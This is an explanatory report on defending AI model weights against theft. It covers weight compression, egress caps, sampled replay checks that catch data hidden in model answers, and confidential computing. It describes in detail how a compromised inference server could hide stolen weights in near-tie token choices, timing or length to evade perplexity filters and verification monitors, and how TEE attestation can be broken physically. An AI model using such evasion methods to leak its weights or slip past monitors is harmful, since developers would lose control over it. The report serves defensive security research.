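The smaller model's results support part of the claim, since it lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The next step, to 28-fold, lowered its score by eight points, and the time estimates assume 32-fold.

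The larger model did much worse. At 11-fold compression it lost 22 points and scored below the intact Qwen2-1.5B, which anyone can download for free. This may be because it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model. A thief with enough hardware could train it for longer, but these results don't show how much of the lost performance that would recover.

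The figure of 100-fold and more comes from a different measurement. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold, and found that the reconstructed weights were still numerically close to the originals. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models. Larger models had smaller numerical errors, so they may be easier to compress, as Brown and colleagues suggest. But small numerical errors are weak evidence that a compressed model keeps its abilities, because errors in billions of weights can add up across the model's layers.

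The tested compression ratios give longer times. At the smaller model's 14-fold compression, the text case takes 431 days and the thief's chance of success is 65 percent. At 5-fold compression, where the larger model lost five points, it takes 1,129 days and the chance is 32 percent. Nobody has published such a test on a model with trillions of weights, so a developer can't safely assume that the lower ratios will hold. The thief also doesn't need a perfect copy if a slightly damaged one can still do what he wants.

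### Changing and marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to do its usual task while keeping the rows of each weight matrix from resembling one another, because compression exploits those similarities. After 100 million tokens of training, the model was 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. In the text case, this would lengthen the theft from 188 days to between 193 and 206.

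The second defence changes the weights while the thief is copying them. Some of a model's matrices work in pairs, and only the product of each pair affects the model's answers. Doubling every number in one matrix and halving every number in the other therefore leaves the answers the same, as do more complicated changes such as rotations. The server could apply a new change every few minutes, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. Buck Shlegeris proposed this in 2023, and Greenblatt also suggested it.

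But because the product stays the same, an attacker on the server can use it to convert every version to a common form before sending anything. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They put the converted layer into a smaller model and got it working again in a few dozen training steps. Restoring all the layers at once proved much harder. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which raised the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly 50 percent and lowered the MMLU score by 6 percent, but they expect a skilled attacker to filter out such simple noise. They conclude that changing the weights isn't enough by itself. It does force the attacker to do more computing on a machine that the developer may be watching.

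The third defence, a forensic watermark, helps the developer trace a theft but doesn't hinder it. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights that together encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server on which that copy of the model ran. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the message. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA A100 accelerator. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

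Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the three because it needs few resources and is fairly robust, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. The 1.2 million tokens are far fewer than the 50 million to a billion they used to repair compressed models, so it is uncertain whether the mark would survive the kind of theft they describe. The developer can read the mark only after getting hold of the stolen weights. That may happen if a thief publishes or sells them, but an intelligence service would probably do neither.

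### The dispute over caps and what they cost customers

RAND's experts had a "heated debate", which RAND didn't settle, about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some called this an incredibly useful tool that would hardly restrict legitimate use. Others thought it was ineffective and impossible to apply to legitimate use without severely harming it.

The answer probably depends on what the service sends. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, a customer who reads ten pages a day and also receives half an hour each of voice and video needs about 38,500 times as much data as one who only reads the ten pages, so no single cap on outgoing data can suit both. They suggest that the server with the language model send only text, which other servers turn into speech or pictures. This protects the language model's weights, but not those of a model that generates video itself.

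Even for a text service, a cap set at the average rate will make customers wait at the busiest hour, while a cap set for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity that an attacker can use at night. Staff can also be heavy users. One of Greenblatt's readers gave the example of an employee who runs thousands of automated tests and wants to analyse the answers on an ordinary workstation. Greenblatt would put a separate set of computers for such work next to the inference servers, with its own cap. Researchers would then have to work on those computers instead of their own workstations.

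Compressing the answers would let the developer lower the cap without sending customers less text. An English word and the space after it take up 48 bits as plain characters, but would take about 1.3 bits at 1 bit per token, so the cap could be 36 times lower. In the GPT-4 example, an attacker who filled the whole connection would then need 43 days to send out the full weights, instead of 1.2. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut that to about three days.

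Rinberg and colleagues tested such compression on real chatbot conversations. A small model trained on the topic of the conversation reduced answers to 9 percent of their size as a plain list of token numbers, or between one and two bits per token. Without this training, the same model reduced them to 18 percent. The customer gets exactly the same text, but both ends have to compute identical predictions, because tiny numerical differences between two machines can make the rest of an answer unreadable.

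Tighter caps require changing the answer. When Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, they got the text down to 3 to 4 percent of its original size. They warn that shortening may remove explanations a learner needs, and that a customer may not know the text has changed.

Their most extreme method lets only ten bits out per problem. The smaller Claude Haiku drafts a solution, sends Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, then uses the answers to revise the draft. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this method let Haiku correct 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. They propose putting the strongest model behind the tightest output cap, where it would answer only such questions, while a smaller model outside wrote everything the customer reads.

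Haiku could have made most of that improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19 percent of its failures on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered them. On one set of competition problems, Haiku did better alone. Opus was also given the correct solutions while answering, which it wouldn't have in real use. For now, a cap of ten bits would give customers little more than the smaller model could by checking its own work.

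## Can checking the model's answers stop a compromised server from leaking?

Even under an egress cap, a compromised server can hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Because the developer owns the model, it can calculate what each answer should have been. Recomputing a small sample of answers can make stealing the whole model far slower and much easier to notice. This check does little to protect short secrets such as decryption keys, and it only works if the attacker doesn't also control the gateway.

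### Why it isn't enough to read the text

Almost any answer can be worded in many ways, so a compromised server can encode stolen data in its choice of wording when it replies to an accomplice outside.

The simplest defence is a pattern filter, which looks for text that resembles raw data, such as long runs of random characters. A more general defence is a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token could in theory carry more than 17 bits, but an attacker who used that full capacity would produce gibberish, which either filter would catch. If he hides fewer bits in each token, he can keep every sentence plausible. The compromised server runs the model, so he can use it to identify which wordings would look suspicious.

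*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) showed that a statistic of this kind is easy to manipulate. The researchers tried to use cross-entropy, the average surprise from which perplexity is calculated, to distinguish a correctly run Llama 3.1 8B from a copy with compressed weights. When they adjusted the compressed copy's randomness so that its average matched the original's, detectors based on cross-entropy did little better than chance.

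Better filters can't stop every leak. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide messages in text that the filter can't distinguish from normal answers, though this may take a lot of computing. The randomness in normal answers limits the length of the hidden message, which can almost reach that limit. A defender therefore gains more by removing that randomness than by checking the answers more closely.

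### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Most of the randomness in a model's answers can be reproduced. The software picks each token using random numbers from a generator, which always produces the same numbers when it starts from the same value, called the seed. vLLM, for example, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "contract" has a score of 2.0 and "agreement" 1.5, and the seed produces 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the next word has to be "agreement". Someone with both the seed and the model can tell that "contract" would be wrong, even though a reader without the seed would accept either word.

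The researchers who recommended matching every outgoing message to a request based their main defence on this fact. The defence, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, has four steps.

1. The gateway records every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the software.
2. A separate verification server, which the attacker must not control, picks a random sample of these records.
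3. The verification server runs the prompt and the answer through its own trusted copy of the model. At each position, it calculates which token the seed should have produced after the text so far.
4. It scores each token by how plausible it is that an honest server would have produced it. The security team investigates when too many tokens score badly.

The verifier takes the answer as sent and checks every token against the ones before it. If it wrote its own answer, the two texts would diverge after the first difference. Checking is also faster, since a model can process a finished text in parallel but has to write a new one token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

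### Why honest runs still differ

If a second run always gave the same result, any difference would reveal tampering, and the attacker could not hide anything in the choice of tokens. But results vary slightly because computers round after every addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

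An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers for each result, and because of rounding, the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the server processes together in one batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result much more.

These differences rarely affect the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched when they repeated a run with the same seed, and that the rest usually had only two or three candidates. In the example above, the totals are 0.3 apart, which is too far for rounding errors to change their order. If the totals were 2.400 and 2.401, either word could come out higher. The verifier has to accept both words in such a near-tie, so the attacker can send data by choosing between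 them.

Developers can remove the variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The 2025 scheme's designers cite a slowdown of about 60 percent, and the verifier then needs the same hardware as the inference server. The verifier would still have to check the answers, because a compromised server can deviate on purpose.

### How much can still get through?

The verifier's score is called the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. Imagine an honest server that computes the next token many times, always with the same text and the same seed σ. Each time, it arrives at slightly different probabilities *p*, and the sampling step turns *p* and σ into a token. The likelihood of a token *t* is the share of runs that produce it:

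*L*(*t* | σ) = probability, over the honest variation in *p*, that Sample(*p*, σ) = *t*

A token that scores well above all the others has a likelihood near 1. Two tokens with nearly equal top scores might have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, and almost all the others have practically 0. Doing so many runs is impractical, so the verifier does one and estimates the results of the others by assuming that the errors in the scores follow a bell curve.

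Theorem 5.1 of the 2025 work turns this measure into a limit on what the attacker can send. Suppose the check accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if the likelihood of the whole answer is at least 2^(−ℓτ). Here τ is the average surprise per token, in bits, that the check tolerates. Because probabilities add up to 1, no more than 2^(ℓτ) different answers can be that likely. The attacker has to choose one of them, so an accepted answer carries at most ℓτ bits. If he tries to send a random secret of *n* bits, his chance of success exceeds that of a blind guess by at most

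ε = (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^*n*

For a 500-token answer and a τ of 0.1, the limit is 50 bits. An attacker who tried to send 60 bits would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The limit holds even if the attacker and his accomplice both know the seed.

The theorem also limits the chance of a false alarm, where the check rejects an honest answer, to at most |*T*|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where |*T*| is the size of the vocabulary. This limit is useless in practice because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it falls below 1 only if τ exceeds 16.6 bits, and such a tolerant check would accept almost anything. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms by experiment.

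The designers did so on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real chatbot prompts. At each position they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept, since that count determines how many bits the attacker could send there. Their likelihood estimate was unreliable for some tokens. About 0.1 percent of the honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got the worst possible score, so they added a second test. A token with a low likelihood counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few candidates, and as "dangerous" if it isn't.

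With both tests, the attacker could send data through Qwen3-30B-A3B at less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum rate. Fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens counted as dangerous. At that rate per token, up to about one in twenty honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm.

In the designers' example, an attacker can copy a 1-terabyte model out of the data centre in 1.25 days under an egress cap of 800 gigabytes a day. (The cap must be in gigabytes, because 800 gigabits a day would make it ten days.) If only 0.5 percent of the traffic can carry stolen data, the theft takes 250 days.

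The factor of 200 exaggerates the benefit because it is measured against an attacker who uses all 17 or so bits of every token and therefore sends gibberish. Brown and colleagues assumed 5 hidden bits per word, which is 3.75 bits per token. The 0.5 percent limit allows a little under 0.09 bits per token, so it slows their attacker about 40-fold. With 200,000 accounts that each run a busy agent, this would still increase the time needed to send a heavily compressed GPT-4 from little more than a day to about seven weeks.

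The measurements also come from ordinary prompts. An attacker with his own accounts could search for prompts that produce unusually many near-ties, and the designers say how much he would gain is an open question. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the check only slightly. Nobody has published such measurements for a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

### Adding up the evidence

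A single mismatch proves little, so the developer needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. The 2025 scheme does not specify one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the obvious rule, which is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. It gave false alarms in 98 to 100 percent of streams of 250 answers from honest servers. For Llama-3.2-3B, one would expect roughly this rate if just four of the 250 test answers contained a dangerous token.

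The same rule never caught an attacker who didn't know the seed. This attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so the tokens counted as suspicious but not as dangerous. The attacker sent an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.09 that the 0.5 percent limit allows. This suggests that the limit holds only if the developer also reacts to too many suspicious tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over many answers. For each model, they first use 250 honest answers to learn how often mismatches occur and how far apart the two highest totals are when they do. Rounding errors mostly reverse near-ties, so a mismatch where the totals are far apart is stronger evidence of tampering. A running score starts at 1, rises when such mismatches become more frequent than in honest traffic, and falls when they stop. The alarm goes off if the score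 reaches 200. For an honest server the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. With an allowance for errors in the honest baseline, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

They tested the method against an attacker who doesn't know the seed and one who does. The attacker who knows the seed can confine his changes to near-ties, where honest servers also differ from the verifier.

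| Model | No seed: bits sent per token | No seed: answers until alarm (median) | Seed known: highest rate tested, bits per token | Seed known: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest stream caused an alarm. The method caught the attacker who lacked the seed every time, within a few answers. Against the attacker who knew the seed, it worked on the first two models at the higher leak rates but rarely or never at the lowest, 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token. It almost always failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest runs produced three to four times as many mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the experts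 are the cause.

On an ordinary inference server, the attacker would know the seed, because the server needs it to pick tokens. The weaker results therefore apply unless the developer moves sampling to a separate machine. The tests were also small, since all 1,000 streams for each setting came from the same 250 answers. However, the accomplice in these tests needed an interface that returns token probabilities. Anthropic's interface doesn't return them, and Google is phasing them out of its own. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think an attacker could manage without these probabilities, but at a lower rate.

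Checking answers can detect a bulk theft early enough to stop it, even if the attacker knows the seed. When every answer from a server running Qwen3-32B carried stolen data at 0.026 bits per token, the method needed a median of 85 checked answers to detect the leak. If the developer checks one answer in 10,000, the server would have sent about 850,000 answers by then, containing little more than a megabyte of stolen data from a model of more than 60 gigabytes. An attacker could dilute the evidence by hiding data in only a few of the server's answers. The developer can counter this by keeping a separate score for each account and each server, but can't know in advance which grouping will expose the attacker.

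A short secret is much harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a 256-bit decryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If the developer checks one answer in 10,000, the chance that it checks any of the 17 is below 0.2 percent.

### What the attacker must not control

The gateway matters most because it writes the log. An attacker who controls both the gateway and the inference server doesn't need to hide anything in answers. The server can send raw weights while the gateway logs a genuine answer in their place. The verifier finds nothing wrong because it checks only the log. It is safer to record messages on a separate device between the two machines. The device signs each record with a key that neither machine has, and it can block any message that doesn't answer a prompt.

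Attackers might also alter the log afterwards. The designers suggest storing a fingerprint of every record in a ledger copied across several independent systems. This would reveal later changes, but not records that were false from the start.

The verification server runs the same model, and often similar software, so an intruder who got into one machine may be able to get into the other. To reduce this risk, the developer can have a separate team run the verification server, or use a version of the code from before the break-in. The developer can also isolate it almost completely, since no customer is waiting for its results and it needs to send out only verdicts. But it holds another copy of the weights, which the developer also has to guard.

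The answers to check must be chosen unpredictably, or the attacker will leak data only through answers that won't be checked. The sampling seed must come from a machine the attacker doesn't control, because a server that chose its own seeds could send information through that choice while every token passed the check. The designers contradict themselves about this. Their threat model lets outside users set the seed, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence it and advises developers not to let users set it.

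Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, even if the large model would have picked another. This gives the attacker more tokens to choose from when hiding data in the answers. The verifier may also have to reproduce the drafting.

### Timing, length and rewriting

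The limit on hidden data covers only the choice of tokens. The designers assume that the attacker has no side channels, but a compromised server has at least two at the inference port. It controls the timing and size of each piece of an answer, and an accomplice can observe both. If delays conveyed one bit per token, timing would leak more than ten times as much data as the 0.5 percent limit allows through the text.

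RAND calls for constant inference time at SL5 to protect against people who learn about a model by querying it. It also calls for added noise and delays against side channels in general. Constant timing works against a compromised server only if another machine enforces it, which is also true of an egress cap. The gateway could send messages of uniform size at a constant rate, which would also protect customers from eavesdroppers but would slow answers down. Random delays would slow answers less, but they give weaker protection because an attacker can repeat a signal until the noise averages out.

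The check already covers part of the length channel, because a model ends its answer by choosing a special end token, which the verifier can score like any other token. The gateway should also separately count answers that break off because of an apparent fault.

In output reconstruction, a separate program, such as a smaller language model, rewords each answer before the customer sees it, keeping the meaning. This destroys data hidden in the exact choice of words, even if nobody recorded the seed. It can't remove data hidden in the content, such as which examples an answer gives. Rewording can also introduce errors, which is a serious drawback for computer code or legal text, and the developer has to pay for it on every answer instead of a small sample.

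### Cost and use

Checking a sample of answers takes little compute. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, 460 randomly chosen answers have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The 2025 scheme's designers estimate that it needs one accelerator for verification for every 200,000 that serve customers. This assumes that the verifier can recognise a single tampered answer, and the later tests show that it often needs dozens. But even if the developer checked a hundred times as many answers, verification would take only one accelerator for every 2,000.

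Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would remove the need to trust a verifier, but they would require far more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove that a model with 7 billion weights computed a single token correctly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proving only a sample of the computation, layer by layer, for models of up to 70 billion weights. Both its authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol in its own inference network.

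Developers also have a commercial reason to verify inference. A fault at Anthropic that made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers once went unnoticed for weeks. Outside companies that serve open models may compress them to save money without telling customers. Karvonen and colleagues designed their method, Token-DiFR, to find such problems. It measures the average gap, over many tokens, between the total of the token the verifier expected and that of the token the provider returned. On three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, it detected compression to 4 bits per weight almost without error from 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the KV cache alone took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest servers used different chips, the method did not detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

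In a second version, Activation-DiFR, the provider also sends short fingerprints of the model's activations, so two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression. But it doesn't detect hidden data, because a compromised server can write any text and then compute correct fingerprints for it.

Karvonen and colleagues released their software for vLLM and used the method to spot-check companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear whether any developer uses verification to guard its weights. One designer of the 2025 scheme works at Anthropic, and the designers thank an engineer for insights from implementing it "in real-world settings", but they don't say where.

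## Does confidential computing protect the weights on a compromised server?

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable even on a machine the attacker controls. Egress caps and answer checks are meant only to stop an attacker who can already read the weights from sending them out. With confidential computing, the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the operating system and the machine's operator can't read. This protects the weights from a hostile operator, which a narrow port can't do. It doesn't protect them from an attacker who exploits the inference program itself, because that program runs inside the TEE and has to use the weights.

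### How the server gets the key

For AI models, the trusted execution environment is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and disables the debugging functions that would let an outsider watch the virtual machine run. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators extend the protected area to include themselves, and they do most of the arithmetic.

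In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, the developer stores only an encrypted copy of the weights, and a key service holds the decryption key. A server with NVIDIA accelerators starts up roughly as follows.

1. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads, from the firmware up to the inference program. Altering a single character changes the hash. These hashes are the "measurements".
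2. The accelerator starts in a similar way. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then produces a signed report of its own measurements, as NVIDIA explains in its account of Hopper.
3. The TEE creates a new pair of keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key that alone can decrypt it. It sends the public key to the key service together with the signed measurements. This is the attestation.
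4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the measurements match the approved software. If they do, it encrypts the weight key with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The programs outside the TEE carry this message but can't read it.
5. The TEE loads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory.
6. The processor encrypts the weights again for the trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them internally.

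Suppose an attacker changes the inference program so that it writes the weights to a disk. The program's hash changes and no longer matches any on the key service's list, so the service doesn't release the key. The attacker can still run the altered program, but it can't decrypt the weights.

Attestation takes little time. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX-protected virtual machine and an NVIDIA H200 accelerator. The researchers ran the checking software on the same computer and skipped one signature check because their processor was a pre-production model, so a real service may need somewhat longer. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay individual requests.

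Some accelerators have no TEE of their own. An operator can still attach such an accelerator to the processor's TEE and block all other software from reaching it, but the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

### A hostile machine or an exploited program

Attackers who have taken over a server can have very different access to the weights. A host controller is an attacker who controls the operating system, the hypervisor or the operator's account. On an ordinary server, he can copy the weights from memory, and the port limits only how he sends them out. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts that memory. He can still switch the server off, delay its messages or copy the encrypted weight file, but he can't read the weights unless he breaks the TEE or gets the key.

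The other attacker sends a malicious request that exploits a flaw in the inference program, such as the memory error in vLLM's video decoder. The program has to read requests inside the TEE, so an attacker who exploits the flaw can run code there, and the processor automatically decrypts memory for any code running in the TEE. Attestation doesn't detect this, because it measures the software as it was loaded, and those measurements stay the same if an attacker hijacks the program later.

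| What the attacker controls | Ordinary server behind a narrow port | TEE behind a narrow port |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, hypervisor or operator's account | Can read the weights | Can't read the weights unless the TEE or the key service fails |
| Inference program | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
| Both | Can read the weights | Can read the weights and pass them to the host |

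In the second row, the port again limits the attacker. The TEE in the reference design has no network connection of its own. It communicates through one predefined tunnel to programs on the host, which forward requests, answers, and traffic to and from storage and the key service. An attacker inside the TEE therefore has to send the weights through that tunnel, where egress caps and answer checks can slow him down. If he also controls the host, only limits enforced on other machines still work.

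A flaw in any software inside the TEE can let an attacker in, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a small program that only loads and runs the model, with as little outside code as possible. They recommend building it from an empty software image and adding only the libraries it needs. Running a whole virtual machine in the TEE is the most convenient option, but it includes an operating system and its services. A production service may also need PyTorch and a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang.

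The operator may not need to exploit a flaw. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can normally run a command that opens a session inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user, even when the memory encryption works as designed. They propose giving the decryption keys only to the inference program, after a second attestation of that program alone, and disabling the functions that copy its memory to a file. The second attestation added about 0.015 seconds. A strict narrow port would exclude the administrator's command because it is a management function.

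The host also carries every message to and from the TEE, so a hostile host can act as a man in the middle. TLS protects the connection to the key service as long as the program inside the TEE checks certificates properly. If it doesn't, the host can pose as the key service and alter what the TEE receives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this type of attack "potentially devastating".

### Who controls the key

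An attacker who can't read the weights in use may attack the key service instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, which can often check attestations already. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account with that provider can find the encrypted weights and their key, change who may use the key, and decrypt the weights without breaching the TEE. The provider itself could do the same. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer has to write the software that verifies attestations, and a mistake there could release the key to an attacker's program.

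The third option is to generate and keep the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's benchmarks as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5. This option is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. A key that exists only in protected memory disappears when the machine restarts, so at least one TEE has to keep running at all times.

An attacker may also be able to exploit an old version of the inference program. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 1 and replaces it with version 2. If the key service still accepts version 1, an attacker can start it on a machine he controls, pass attestation without forging anything and use the flaw to read the weights. The developer has to remove the old measurements from the approved list as soon as the replacement is running. The list must also exclude any TEE started in debug mode, which lets an outsider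 watch the program run.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program is safe. An attacker who gets into the computer that builds the inference program can insert code before anyone computes the program's hash, and the developer then approves the malicious version. One defence is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source code and compare the results. If an attacker has inserted code on one build computer, its output differs from the others.

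For particularly risky models with strictly controlled access, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging each use of the key. Neither measure protects unencrypted copies of the weights elsewhere. Training a model outside a TEE produces such copies, which the developer has to destroy or guard separately.

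### Is the accelerator's memory encrypted?

Published descriptions differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps them encrypted there. Jain, Go and Mahajan write in *CloakLM* (2026) that the accelerator controls access to this memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because encrypting the memory would slow down every calculation.

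NVIDIA's white paper fits the second account. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the accelerator decrypting data while moving it into "internal protected storage". Hardware firewalls then block the processor and neighbouring accelerators from reading the protected region. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantee as given, so their experiments don't test whether it holds.

The difference matters mainly for an attacker with physical access to the machine, since the firewall stops a software-only attacker either way. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker with physical access could read the weights directly by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware. They didn't demonstrate this on an accelerator in confidential mode, and it would be difficult because the memory chips on NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators sit in the same package as the processor. The weakness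 is real, but nobody has publicly shown what it would take to exploit it.

### The physical attacks of 2025

The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it sits on modules that a technician can unplug. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
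|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and others) | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from Intel's SGX, and a way around AMD's SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue University) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The secret key with which a machine signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and secret keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP |

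SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and affects TDX, which many confidential AI services use. TEE.fail also used the stolen keys to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, so a workload could run unprotected while its owner received proof that it was protected.

That result threatens the whole start-up sequence, because a key service that accepts a forged attestation will send the weight key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker can decrypt the weights. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key at home, without entering the developer's data centre. The developer can make this much harder by accepting only machines it has registered. The attacker would then need physical access to one of those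 machines, which a dishonest technician might have.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description of the products, but it leaves a gap in the protection of weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires the TEE to include protections against physical attack at SL4 and SL5. A processor whose attestation key can be extracted with equipment costing less than $1,000 doesn't meet that condition by itself, so somebody also has to keep attackers away from the machine.

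### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM as an extra defence against attackers who can read the accelerator's memory or eavesdrop on its connection to the processor. Serving programs normally store each layer of a model in one large block and load the layers in order, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across many small pages. The inference program keeps a map of where the pages are, so it can use the weights as before.

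Researchers tested CloakLM by copying the memory of NVIDIA L40S accelerators and trying to reassemble the models. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64-megabyte pieces in the same time. Scattering the model's memory pages took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator and didn't measurably slow the answers. CloakLM also fills the link to the processor with dummy traffic while the model loads. This increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still too short to be much of an obstacle to a thief.

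We can infer little about a patient attacker from the eight-hour limit. A thief with a complete copy can spend months on his own computers trying to reassemble the pages, and the weights may contain statistical clues about which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues say they want to raise the attacker's costs and don't claim to make theft impossible. CloakLM also depends on the operating system, hypervisor and drivers being trustworthy. An intruder on a compromised server can read the map, so CloakLM doesn't protect the weights from him.

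### What confidential mode costs

In benchmarks published in 2026, confidential computing reduced speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. At the high end, Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode cut the tokens per second of Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 accelerator by 35 to 63 percent, with smaller losses when the server processed more requests together.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100 from Google Cloud and tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With confidential computing on, the first token took 22 and 28 percent longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues report that throughput fell by 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divided the difference by the confidential speed. Relative to the normal speed, throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. They had also turned off Secure Boot, which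 checks the signatures of the software that starts the machine, so the server wasn't fully secured.

Newer hardware does better in tests by companies that sell the technology. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found losses of a few percent on well-configured B200 accelerators. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights on a server with its B300 accelerators.

| Benchmark | Accelerators | Model | Loss of throughput |
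|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | About 3% |
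| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

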